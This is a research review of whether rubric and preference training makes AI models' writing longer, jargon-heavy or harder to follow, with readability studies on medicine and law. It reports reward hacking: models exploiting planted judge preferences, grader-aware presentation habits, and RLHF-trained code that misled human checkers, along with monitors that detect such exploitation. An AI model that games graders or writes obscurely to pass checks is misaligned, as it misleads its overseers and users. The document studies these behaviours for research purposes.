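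The same model's overall rating fell less on HealthBench questions, by only 0.24, and its answers grew by about two thirds. The decline was also smaller when a stronger judge was used in training. According to GPT-5.4, overall quality on the medical questions fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. On the science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

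### Criteria for inclusion and criteria for faults

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics themselves explain much of the remaining decline. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2% of the total weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content had 8.6%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
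|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

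The model also never receives the rubric in training. When the researchers gave the untrained model each medical rubric as a set of instructions, its average score from the panel was 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric, so it could already meet most of the criteria when they were provided. Without the rubric, an answer that includes more points has more chances to meet a criterion, and points that match no criterion usually don't lower its score.

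A false statement may not lower an answer's score either. An answer passes or fails a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" as a whole, so after the first error, further errors don't lower its score on that criterion. The original model already failed most criteria of this type.

A model can meet a criterion without giving a better answer. Shan and Shao point out that it can satisfy criteria that call for safety warnings by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. The share of these criteria that the model met more than doubled during training, while its safety rating, judged without the rubric, fell slightly.

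When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). They did not tend to have a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01), so the model may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once, so they can't be sure that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

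The results show that training against rubrics can make answers longer, less relevant and less accurate. They don't show whether it also makes them obscure, because none of the ratings measured whether a patient could follow the text. Even the conciseness scale gives its highest mark when "every sentence earns its place", which could be true of a short answer full of unexplained medical terms.

This experiment provides little evidence about jargon, but what there is suggests that training reduced it. One of the style criteria requires "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand", and the share of style criteria that the model met rose by 5.7 points. That category also covers formatting, so the model's wording may not have become any plainer. These rubrics gave most of their weight to specific facts and some of the rest to plain language, so a rubric that credited a general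 impression of depth would better test whether rewarding apparent expertise leads to jargon.

### Planting a preference in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many preferences a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known preference to the score:

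training score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, 0 if not)

The researchers call this set-up CHERRL. It records the two parts separately, so they could see when the training score kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

They planted preferences for particular words, polite closing phrases, a particular format, and self-praise, but none for jargon or complexity. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, with each preference on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions.

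The model exploited the planted preference in six of the eight runs. The table shows when this began and the odds ratio for the first 60 updates. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers with high ordinary rubric scores than in other answers.

| Planted preference | Task | Exploitation began at update | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closings | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| "Feel free" closings | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
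| "Empower" and related words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Polite closings | Instructions | Never | – |
| Particular format | Medical | Never | – |

The model generally found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Wang and colleagues suggest ordinary training makes such features more common at first, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. They think the two failures occurred because the features were rare in those tasks, so the judge had few examples to reward.

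Once the model had discovered a preference, it seemed to exploit it faster when the feature was easier to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, closings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly after the model found it.

The size of the bonus mattered less. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made exploitation start earlier, at update 70 instead of 133 for "feel free" closings and at update 262 instead of 316 for the three-part format. This fits how GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels much of any increase in a bonus that is already large.

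If the same pattern holds for jargon, a model should quickly learn to exploit a judge's preference for it. Good answers to professional questions often contain technical terms, and a language model can easily add more. The closest test is the run with "empower", in which the model learned to fill its answers with that word only because the judge rewarded it.

But the planted preferences were much stronger and more consistent than any known preference for jargon. Even the smallest bonus equaled 30% of the full rubric score, and every answer with the feature received it. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred jargon on some questions and plain wording on others. Such a mixed preference might teach a model when to use jargon, or might mostly cancel out.

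Exploiting the judge also made the models worse at their tasks. On a separate instruction-following test, training without a planted preference raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, but the models that had exploited a preference scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a planted preference raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the three models that had exploited one scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Two of those three still did better than the original model, so a developer who looked only at HealthBench might not have noticed a problem.

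Looking at individual answers might not have revealed it either, because one answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and so would one with a few too many technical terms. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training records without the planted bonus, and the agent detected the exploitation in all six runs by comparing answers from different stages. A simpler monitor that looked at one stage at a time missed it in all three medical runs.

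### Has anyone measured jargon or reading level?

No published study appears to have trained a model against a rubric that credits depth or expertise and then measured the jargon or readability of its answers. Studies have found that training against rubrics leads to longer answers and more unwanted content, but the claim that it also makes answers more obscure is still an inference from how judges behave and how training works. Several studies cover part of this proposed causal chain, but none covers all of it.

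Some researchers have measured reading level after training with other kinds of reward. *RLPF* (2024) trained a model to summarise people's online activity, rewarding summaries that helped another model make predictions about those people. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where a higher score means easier text, the summaries' scores rose from 60 to 64 on one dataset and from 12 to 20 on another, but fell from 47 to 23 on a third. Evidently, a reward unrelated to style could change reading level in either direction.

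*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of a side effect. After training to follow instructions about style, a model correctly made a text less formal, but the Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. The words became slightly shorter, but the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. This is one text, chosen to illustrate a different change in the model's behaviour, so it can't show how often the side effect occurs.

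Training can change how much jargon a model uses. *RephQA* (2025) used a version of GRPO to reward readable answers to public-health questions. The answers' average grade level fell by 41.4%, and a measure of professional terms fell by 73.3%, though some answers became less accurate. A reward for professional terms could probably produce a large change in the opposite direction.

Working towards a rubric can also make text easier to read. In *RubRIX* (2026), language models revised their answers to caregivers using a rubric about the risks of bad advice. After two rounds of revision, a readability measure based on word and sentence length had improved by about 27%. The models received no training, but the result suggests that a rubric's effect depends on what it credits.

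### A slight preference for certain words

The most relevant evidence on vocabulary comes from training on people's preferences rather than on rubrics. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. One version had been trained only to predict text, while the other had been trained further, in part on people's choices between answers.

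The further-trained version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often, "generalizability" 32 times as often, and "necessitate" 16 times as often. "Nuanced" increased the most, to about 84 times as often, but the exact multiple is unreliable because the other version used the word only about once in 2.3 million words. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the further-trained version used significantly more often than the other version. It also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

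To test whether people's preferences could explain the overuse of certain words, Juzek and Ward had the further-trained model write many versions of the same abstracts. They chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the overused words and one that had few. They then recruited 400 people to choose between the versions, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they had 4,039 choices. In 52.4% of them, people chose the version with more of the overused words.

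The earlier formula shows how training could magnify this preference, which otherwise seems too slight to explain such large changes in vocabulary. If a reward model learned the preference exactly, the difference in score would be ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476) = 0.096. At a β of 0.05, the best policy would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 7, and at 0.02 by about 120. The true effect on any single word would be smaller, because the preference was for whole abstracts that contained many of these words.

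Juzek and Ward can't prove that preference training caused the change, because the two versions of Llama also differed in other training, such as following instructions and using tools. They consider these less likely causes, but they had no version that lacked only the preference training.

Of these words, "necessitate" is needlessly complex, because "require" or "need" would usually do. But "generalizability" is useful to researchers, and most readers can understand "nuanced". A model that overuses these words may sound more academic without being much harder to follow.

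### Training that made answers harder to check

Answers can also become hard to follow when training doesn't reward apparent expertise. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to solve primary-school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The models became more accurate, but people with limited time found their solutions harder to check. The reward didn't depend on whether people could follow the solutions, so the models could improve their scores with solutions very different from those people write.

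Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded solutions for convincing a smaller model, trained to catch incorrect ones, as well as for being correct. People found these solutions easier to check, but the model was less accurate than when it was rewarded only for correctness. So if a model trained against a rubric began to write obscurely, the cause might be that the rubric didn't reward clarity, rather than that it rewarded expertise.

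In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a similar loss of clarity in computer code. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Reward models trained on people's judgements scored the answers. Programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests, because the researchers had found that people mostly relied on simple tests themselves. After training, people had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

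Training made people approve the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more accurate. The share of incorrect programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The incorrect programs also became harder to read, with more complicated structures and fewer helper functions, which are small named parts that make a program easier to follow. People who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the incorrect programs often passed.

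The experiment had serious faults, though it looks like a case where obscurity helped wrong answers to pass. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the models had received only a short extract of each story. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the extract didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen the story at all, so a persuasive argument was almost the only thing that could earn a reward.

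Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, and they saw no sign of reward hacking, though they didn't repeat the tests with people. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that withholding the stories from a reward model was a deliberate choice to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

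The programming experiment had a different fault, a limit of 384 tokens (words or parts of words) per program. A longer program would be cut off and fail its tests, so the limit may have taught the model to write dense, less readable code, whether or not such code helped to fool anyone. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of its results.

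## Are released models hard to read, and is grading the cause?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model that can work for hours or days on one task, such as building software. Anthropic warns in its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that the model can be hard to follow after a long task. It may string abbreviations together with arrows, go deep into technical detail, refer to reasoning the user never saw, or use overly technical phrasing.

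Anthropic recommends telling the model that its final message is for someone who saw none of the work. The suggested instructions also ask for complete sentences without "labels you made up earlier" and put clarity ahead of brevity. Anthropic doesn't report how often the problem occurs or how much the instructions help. But if these few sentences help at all, Fable 5 can write more plainly than it does by default.

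The made-up labels are a different problem from jargon such as "viscoelastic", which food scientists know and anyone else can look up. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a forum post by a user of AI coding agents, lists examples such as "3-submission backtest budget" and "deception-affordance example". The user had to ask the model what "deception-affordance example" meant, because there was nowhere to look it up.

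### Hidden reasoning and later versions

Fable 5 also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer restrictions, describes this reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Developers who use Fable 5 receive only a summary of the reasoning, so its density mainly affects people who monitor the model for signs of misbehaviour. Dense reasoning doesn't show that the model's answers are obscure, but some of the shorthand may carry over into them, since Anthropic suggests instructing the model to drop the vocabulary it built up while working.

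Version 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic describes the model's writing as generally better, with fewer stock phrases and less unexplained jargon, but sometimes denser, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Reviewers at the technology newsletter Every found that it explained its work in plain language. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 does not mention dense reasoning text, which is only weak evidence that the reasoning became clearer.

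Anthropic also has a new complaint about version 5.1's "mannered prose". The DAIR.AI Academy tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces the company's suggested instruction against it. One example is "a dial worth turning" in place of "a parameter worth varying". The metaphor uses shorter and more familiar words, so a readability formula would rate it as easier than the literal phrase, but a reader has to work out what the dial stands for.

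These are a company's descriptions of its own products, and they include no measurements. They suggest that the kind of difficulty changed between two versions released three months apart. Fable 5.1 seems to use less unexplained jargon, but its sentences can be longer and more figurative.

### Other companies' models

Claude is easy to single out because Anthropic describes these faults openly. A developer that published no such warning could have the same problem.

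One reader of the forum post reported a similar fault in Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After correcting a calculation in a document, the models would write something like "the result is 10, not 5", which confuses anyone who never saw the 5. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay by a researcher who trains language models, criticises the chatty style of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and large Qwen models. But that complaint is about dull and unpleasant writing, which can still be easy to understand. Neither source ranks the companies or discusses Google's Gemini.

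Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, measured the style of OpenAI's GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. They gave each model the beginning of a human-written text, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared the result with what the author wrote next. The texts included fiction, news and academic articles.

The models trained to follow instructions used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, about 1.5 to 2 times as often as the human authors. They used present participial clauses, such as "releasing gas" in "The yeast eats sugar, releasing gas", 2 to 5 times as often. Base versions of Llama, trained only to predict text, were closer to the human authors.

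Noun-heavy text is not always hard to read, and these models date from 2024. Still, Hake and Williams's graders tended to prefer this noun-heavy style.

### Papers submitted to a management journal

More recently, the editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed 6,957 papers submitted since January 2021 (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *More Versus Better*). They used detection software to estimate how much of each abstract an AI model had written. A test on 230 full manuscripts suggested that the abstract is a reasonable guide to the rest of a paper, though not always.

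The average abstract was 1.28 standard deviations harder to read on the Flesch reading-ease scale in January 2026 than in January 2021. Readability barely changed from 2013 until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then fell steeply. Abstracts with more AI writing tended to be harder to read (a correlation of about −0.4). The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, with reading ease in standard deviations from the average.

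| Estimated AI writing | Papers | Reading ease | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | +0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Abstracts with more AI writing were harder to read and had more jargon and nominalisations. But they also used the passive voice less, hedged less, and included more specific details, such as numbers.

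The fall of 1.28 compares two single months, so it is probably not a good estimate of the long-term change. It is nearly as large as the 1.31 gap between the first and last rows of the table. If both figures use the same scale, a growing share of AI-written papers can't explain the whole fall, because some papers in January 2026 still had little AI writing. Either that month was unusual or newer models were writing harder abstracts than older ones.

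Among papers with similar amounts of AI writing, an abstract that was one standard deviation easier to read was 2.3 percentage points less likely to be rejected without review, so the editors didn't reward harder prose. AI writing had a much stronger association with rejection. An abstract written wholly by AI was about 19 points more likely to be rejected without review than one with no AI writing, even after Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for readability and for whether all the authors worked outside English-speaking countries.

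The AI writing itself may not have caused the rejections. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI writing was no longer significantly associated with rejection, but readability was. Heavy AI use may have been most common among authors whose papers would have done poorly in review anyway. The readability result is consistent with the ICLR reviews, in which complex vocabulary was no longer associated with higher scores by 2025.

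These data are good evidence that abstracts people write with AI are often harder to read than those they write themselves. The data don't record which models the authors used or what they asked for, so we can't tell whether the models would write this way by default.

### Six possible causes

Several kinds of training and use could make a model's writing obscure, and more than one could be doing so. Each would cause different kinds of difficulty in different places.

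| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Grading rewards apparent expertise | Recognised technical terms in answers of any length, mostly where the judge can't check the content |
| Judges see the whole task history | Shorthand and private labels after long tasks, which make sense to anyone who followed the work |
| Models learn to write for other AI agents | Text that other models understand better than people do |
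| Human raters prefer certain words | Overuse of those words in answers of any length, but only after training on people's preferences |
| Models learn from academic text | The same difficulty in the base model |
| Users ask for scholarly prose | Difficult academic writing, but plain answers to plain requests |

### Shorthand after long tasks

The idea that judges see too much comes from *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*. Suppose an AI agent spends an hour going through a bakery's records to find out why some loaves are too small. It notices that Monday's dough uses yeast left in a warm room all weekend, and starts to call this "the Monday deficit". Its final message to the baker is "Small loaves → Monday deficit."

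A judge who has read the whole record knows what the label means, but the baker has read none of it and can't tell what went wrong. If the rubric requires a clear message, the judge may give a message that uses the label the same credit for clarity as one that explains the problem with the yeast. If the rubric also rewards brevity, the message with the label scores higher.

Anthropic's warning about Fable 5 fits this explanation well. The trouble appears after long tasks and includes made-up labels and references to reasoning the user never saw. A reward for apparent expertise would not obviously produce either. References to unseen reasoning make a message confusing without making its author look more learned. "Overly technical phrasing" and "deep implementation detail", however, could well impress a judge looking for depth.

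The post presents this explanation as an outsider's guess and reports no experiment. It also gives a simpler reason that doesn't involve judges: the model can't tell how closely a person has been following its work. People similarly misjudge what a listener knows when they explain a long project to someone new. Training a model with judges who see only the final message could separate the two explanations. If the model's shorthand largely disappeared, the judges' extra knowledge was probably responsible. A reader of the post proposes showing the judge a random fragment of the work instead, so that each part has to make sense on its own.

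A related guess, from a user's post about Claude's style ("Claudish"), is that models may have learned to revise documents mainly by revising code (slhck.info, 2026). A programmer reviewing a change usually sees the old version beside the new one, so a comment about the difference is helpful, but someone reading a finished report sees only the new version. This would explain why models write phrases like "the result is 10, not 5", but not why messages they write from scratch are hard to read.

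The forum post also suggests that models learn to write for other models. Fable 5 can divide a task among several copies of itself, called subagents, and exchange messages with them. If training rewards the success of the whole group, the copies could settle on wording that is efficient for them but awkward for people to read.

If final messages are hard to read because models write them for other agents, another model should understand them when a person with equal knowledge of the subject would not. Researchers could test this by giving the messages, without the task history, to people and to models that hadn't done the work, then asking both groups the same questions. If the models did much better, writing for agents would be a plausible cause. If neither group understood the messages, missing context would be the more likely problem.

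Writing for another model doesn't have to make text obscure. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, a model's maths solutions became easier for people to check when they had to convince a smaller model. But the smaller model had to catch wrong solutions, and a subagent that only has to carry out an instruction may be able to follow much worse writing. One reader of the forum post argues that weak models and uninformed people misunderstand things in different ways, so a message that is clear to one may not be clear to the other.

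The dense reasoning text in Mythos 5 is hard to explain as a display of expertise, because users don't see it. Judges could have rewarded it for looking expert only if they scored the reasoning as well as the answers. Training may instead produce jargon because jargon is a compact way for the model to keep track of its work.

### Scholarly wording in ordinary prose

Models overuse words such as "intricate", and they turn many verbs into nouns when they continue a short text. Shorthand from long tasks can't explain these habits, because they appear in writing with little or no earlier context.

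Models probably learn the vocabulary from academic text in their training data, but that can't be the whole explanation. Base models learn from the same text, yet Reinhart and colleagues found that they write more like humans than models with further training do. Juzek and Ward found the same pattern in medical abstracts, where the human writing was already as academic as the task required.

*Why AI writing is mid* also attributes the accepted style of chatbots almost entirely to the training that follows text prediction. But that training has many parts, and comparing the two versions doesn't show which part caused the difference.

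Authors' own requests could explain part of the change at *Organization Science*. Authors who want to impress an editor may ask a chatbot to make an abstract sound more academic, just as most of the Stanford students Oppenheimer describes used complicated language in their essays. But two findings suggest that models add difficulty without such requests. Reinhart and colleagues asked models only to continue a text in the same style, and the models still used more nominalisations than the original writers. Gartenberg and colleagues also found worse writing in peer reviews that relied heavily on AI, and anonymous reviewers have less reason to ask for impressive prose.

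In a direct test, researchers would ask several models to write the same abstract with no style instruction, with a request for academic language, and with a request for plain language. If only the academic version were harder to read than a human abstract, the users' requests would be the cause.

There is more direct evidence that human raters' preferences are a cause. Juzek and Ward tested these preferences and found a slight one for the overused words, which training could magnify. This explanation also predicts the observed kind of change, a large rise in particular words after preference training. It explains little about the use of arrows and private labels, which seem unlikely to please someone comparing two finished abstracts.

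Raters' preference for certain words may partly be a preference for apparent expertise. A person might choose "intricate" over "complicated" because it makes the writer sound knowledgeable, or because it seems livelier or more exact. We can't tell which from the choices alone. Researchers could help separate these reasons by having raters score each version's expertise, clarity and appeal separately, then checking which score best predicts their choices.

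The way companies pay raters might also lead human feedback to favor simpler answers. *Why AI writing is mid* points out that the people who create training data often earn a fixed amount per item, which gives them a reason to avoid answers that take longer to read or write. But a rater in a hurry may also judge an answer by its vocabulary instead of its content. Which effect is stronger could depend on the task, since people paid to write answers save time by keeping them simple, while people choosing between two long answers save time by skimming.

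The same essay gives a reason models might write poorly even if no one prefers poor writing. Developers train models on many goals at once, and success in mathematics or coding is much easier to measure than good style. Clarity can then decline as a side effect of other improvements, as it did when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers.

### How much can grading explain?

Anthropic's Fable 5 system card offers the closest thing to direct evidence that graders shape how a released model presents its work. During training, the model sometimes seemed aware that it would be graded. To look for this awareness in coding tasks, Anthropic sampled 50 points in each transcript and used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Another model then judged whether those descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

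Awareness of being graded was more common in tasks where Anthropic thought the model could exploit an AI grader, and it increased in those tasks during training. Most of it was passive, as if the model were noting that it would receive a grade. In some cases, the descriptions suggested that the model was choosing what to write to satisfy the grader. The translation tool can invent things, so the researchers checked its results against a second method, which showed a similar pattern.

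They then tested whether this awareness affected behaviour. They compared the model's internal activity on a sentence about writing code and on versions that also mentioned a grader. The difference gave them a pattern associated with being graded. They suppressed that pattern while the model worked, gently enough that the quality of its output barely changed. For comparison, they also suppressed a pattern taken from two unrelated sentences about a train.

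Suppressing the model's awareness of graders reduced some of its presentation habits. The habits studied included flagging minor decisions as judgement calls and drawing attention to its own good conduct. Anthropic considers these effects mostly superficial and the habits "not even obviously desirable".

This is evidence that graders encouraged surface features of little value and that a model learned to produce them partly because it expected a grade, which is an important part of the proposed causal chain. These features suggest a careful worker, much as jargon suggests an expert. But Anthropic does not name jargon among the habits, and the tests covered only coding. The researchers also used a version of the model that differed from the released one in ways that could change the results. They found that the model's awareness of graders was less active in ordinary use, so habits that depend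 on it may be weaker outside training.

The rest of the evidence that rewarding apparent expertise makes models harder to read is indirect. Some readers take jargon as a sign of expertise, and some older reward models chose jargon more often than people did, but no published study appears to show that training with a rubric increases it. Developers seldom publish the rubrics they use to train their leading models, so it is hard to know how much those rubrics reward sounding expert.

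Missing context is currently the best explanation for private labels and shorthand after long tasks, although nobody has shown whether the judges or something else caused it. Scholarly wording in shorter texts more likely comes from the training that follows text prediction. The best-supported part of that explanation is that people prefer certain words. Rewarding apparent expertise could strengthen those preferences, and could also encourage unnecessary technical detail in reports on long tasks.

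An experiment with four copies of one model could separate the two main explanations that involve grading. A judge who sees the whole task history would grade two copies, and a judge who sees only the final message would grade the other two. Within each pair, one rubric would credit expert depth and the other would give the same weight to specific facts. People who had not followed the work would then read the final messages and answer questions about them.

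If the judge's extra context is the cause, the first two copies should use more unexplained labels under either rubric. If rewarding apparent expertise is the cause, the two copies with the depth criterion should use more technical terms, even when the judge sees only the final message. Their readers should also understand less and learn nothing extra.

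## When is the more technical answer the better one?

Suppose a patient shows a chatbot their heart test results and asks what is wrong. "You have an irregular heartbeat" is easy to read, but it covers several conditions that differ in risk and treatment. "Atrial fibrillation" names one of them. The patient can look the term up, compare the chatbot's advice with other sources, and tell a pharmacist which condition they have.

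Technical terms can also be shorter than their explanations. "Gluten" replaces "the protein network that forms when flour takes up water", which saves a lot of space in an answer that mentions it six times. And a term can include a qualification that a paraphrase leaves out. A "statistically significant" difference between two drugs is, roughly, one that chance alone would rarely produce. Rewording this as "an important difference" changes the claim, because a statistically significant difference can be too small for a patient to notice.

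Lawyers have another argument for familiar technical wording. In Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, the law professor Jeremy Telman points out that courts may already have ruled on what an old phrase means. A lawyer who replaces it risks the next court reading the new phrase differently than intended. Eric Martínez, a lawyer and cognitive scientist, replies that truly watertight wording might never have ended up in court. His reply is incomplete, because the court case may have settled the meaning.

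Giving both the technical wording and a plain explanation can mislead readers if the two differ in meaning. Simple Justice's *For Whom Should Lawyers Write?* (2022) argues that a contract with two versions of a clause may say two different things, and that courts interpret ambiguity against whoever drafted it. Chatbot answers seldom have legal force, but someone who reads "statistically significant (that is, important)" will probably remember "important", which is not what the term means.

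### Explanations that slow experts down

Even a correct explanation can get in the way of a reader who doesn't need it. Psychologists call it the "expertise reversal effect" when teaching that helps beginners is useless, or even harmful, to people who know more. The usual account is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner needs the extra explanation to follow the text, but a more knowledgeable reader has to match it with what they already know, which leaves less attention for anything new.

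Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) summarises a 1996 study in which Danielle McNamara and three colleagues tested whether a text can spell out too much. In their second experiment, junior high school students each read one of four versions of a science text. The researchers independently varied how clearly the text connected neighbouring sentences and how clearly it connected each part to the overall topic. For example, "Because the dough traps the gas, the loaf swells" states a connection that "The dough traps the gas. The loaf swells" leaves the reader to infer. Afterwards, the students recalled the text, answered written questions and sorted key words into groups.

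Students who knew little about the subject learned more from a well-connected text, while those who knew more benefited from the least connected one. The more knowledgeable students benefited mainly when they had to draw inferences or solve problems, rather than just remember what the text said. McNamara and her colleagues think the gaps made these students work out the connections for themselves.

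There is a lot of evidence for the general pattern. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of 176 results from 60 studies, with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned more, by about half a standard deviation, when teaching gave them a lot of support, while people with more knowledge learned more with less support.

These results support leaving out explanations, but not using harder words. A food chemist doesn't need a definition of gluten, but gains nothing useful from working out that "volumetric expansion of the loaf results from" means "the loaf rises because". The studies also measured learning, where extra effort can help later, whereas someone whose dough hasn't risen may only want to know how to fix it.

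"Expertise" here means knowledge of a specific task, not a high level of professional skill, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. A law professor can be a beginner at baking, and McNamara's more knowledgeable readers were schoolchildren.

### Easy reading and overconfidence

Plain wording may also make beginners overconfident. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople short texts that argued for medical claims. Some texts were full of technical terms, and others used familiar words. People who read the easy texts agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement, and were less inclined to consult an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect. It is worrying because the medical questions were equally complicated in both versions, and understanding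 the words did not enable anyone to tell whether the claims were true.

The effect also appears with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Scharrer's team gave 73 German adults articles on medical research. Half the articles came from the popular press and half from digests for experts. Both kinds persuaded people, but the press articles were more persuasive, and their readers were less likely to say they needed an expert. The press articles also had less detail, so the wording may not have been the only cause.

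In a later experiment, reported in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) recruited 43 German students who strongly believed that people are the main cause of climate change. Each student read two texts that fitted this belief, about methane emissions and the clearing of forests, and two that contradicted it, about the sun and the Earth's orbit. One text of each kind was easy and the other was full of technical terms and abbreviations. The claim itself was always in plain language. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7.

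| Rating | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

When a text agreed with the students' beliefs, easy wording raised the first three ratings by about a point and lowered the students' wish to rely on an expert by about as much. Wording made no significant difference when the text contradicted their beliefs. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that difficult words and unwelcome claims both remind people of how little they know.

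This may be the best argument for giving laypeople difficult answers. A chatbot user who reads an easy-to-read explanation of a false health claim may see no reason to ask a doctor, whereas jargon might have made them hesitate. But jargon also makes people hesitate over true claims. Methane from human activity is a major cause of climate change, so the students who agreed more after reading the easy text weren't making a mistake.

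Some of the extra confidence may also be justified, because plain texts help people understand. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, people answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading medical reports that ChatGPT had simplified, compared with 62.2% after the originals. The easiness experiments mostly measured what readers felt and intended, so they can't show how much of the confidence was misplaced.

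The strength of the effect varies. *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) found that easy wording did not affect how trustworthy people considered a summary. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students animated summaries of psychology research. The plain versions seemed more credible (5.16 versus 4.56 out of 7) and made viewers more confident that they could evaluate the research (3.52 versus 3.11), but viewers were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information.

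One remedy is to write plainly and warn readers about what they can't judge, but the evidence for this is mixed. Salzmann and colleagues review earlier studies in which telling people that a topic was complex or controversial weakened the easiness effect but didn't remove it. They also tested a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the effect, which made no significant difference.

### What makes contracts hard to read

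Law is a good test of whether experts need difficult language, because its concepts are specialised and mistakes are expensive. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with other kinds of English, using about 10 million words of text. The contracts had far more passive verbs, rare words, unusual capitals and centre-embedded clauses.

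A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause. "The gas that the yeast that the baker added gives off makes the loaf swell" has two, and readers have to remember "the gas" until they find out what it does. "The baker added yeast. The yeast gives off gas, which makes the loaf swell" is much easier to read, although it uses almost the same words.

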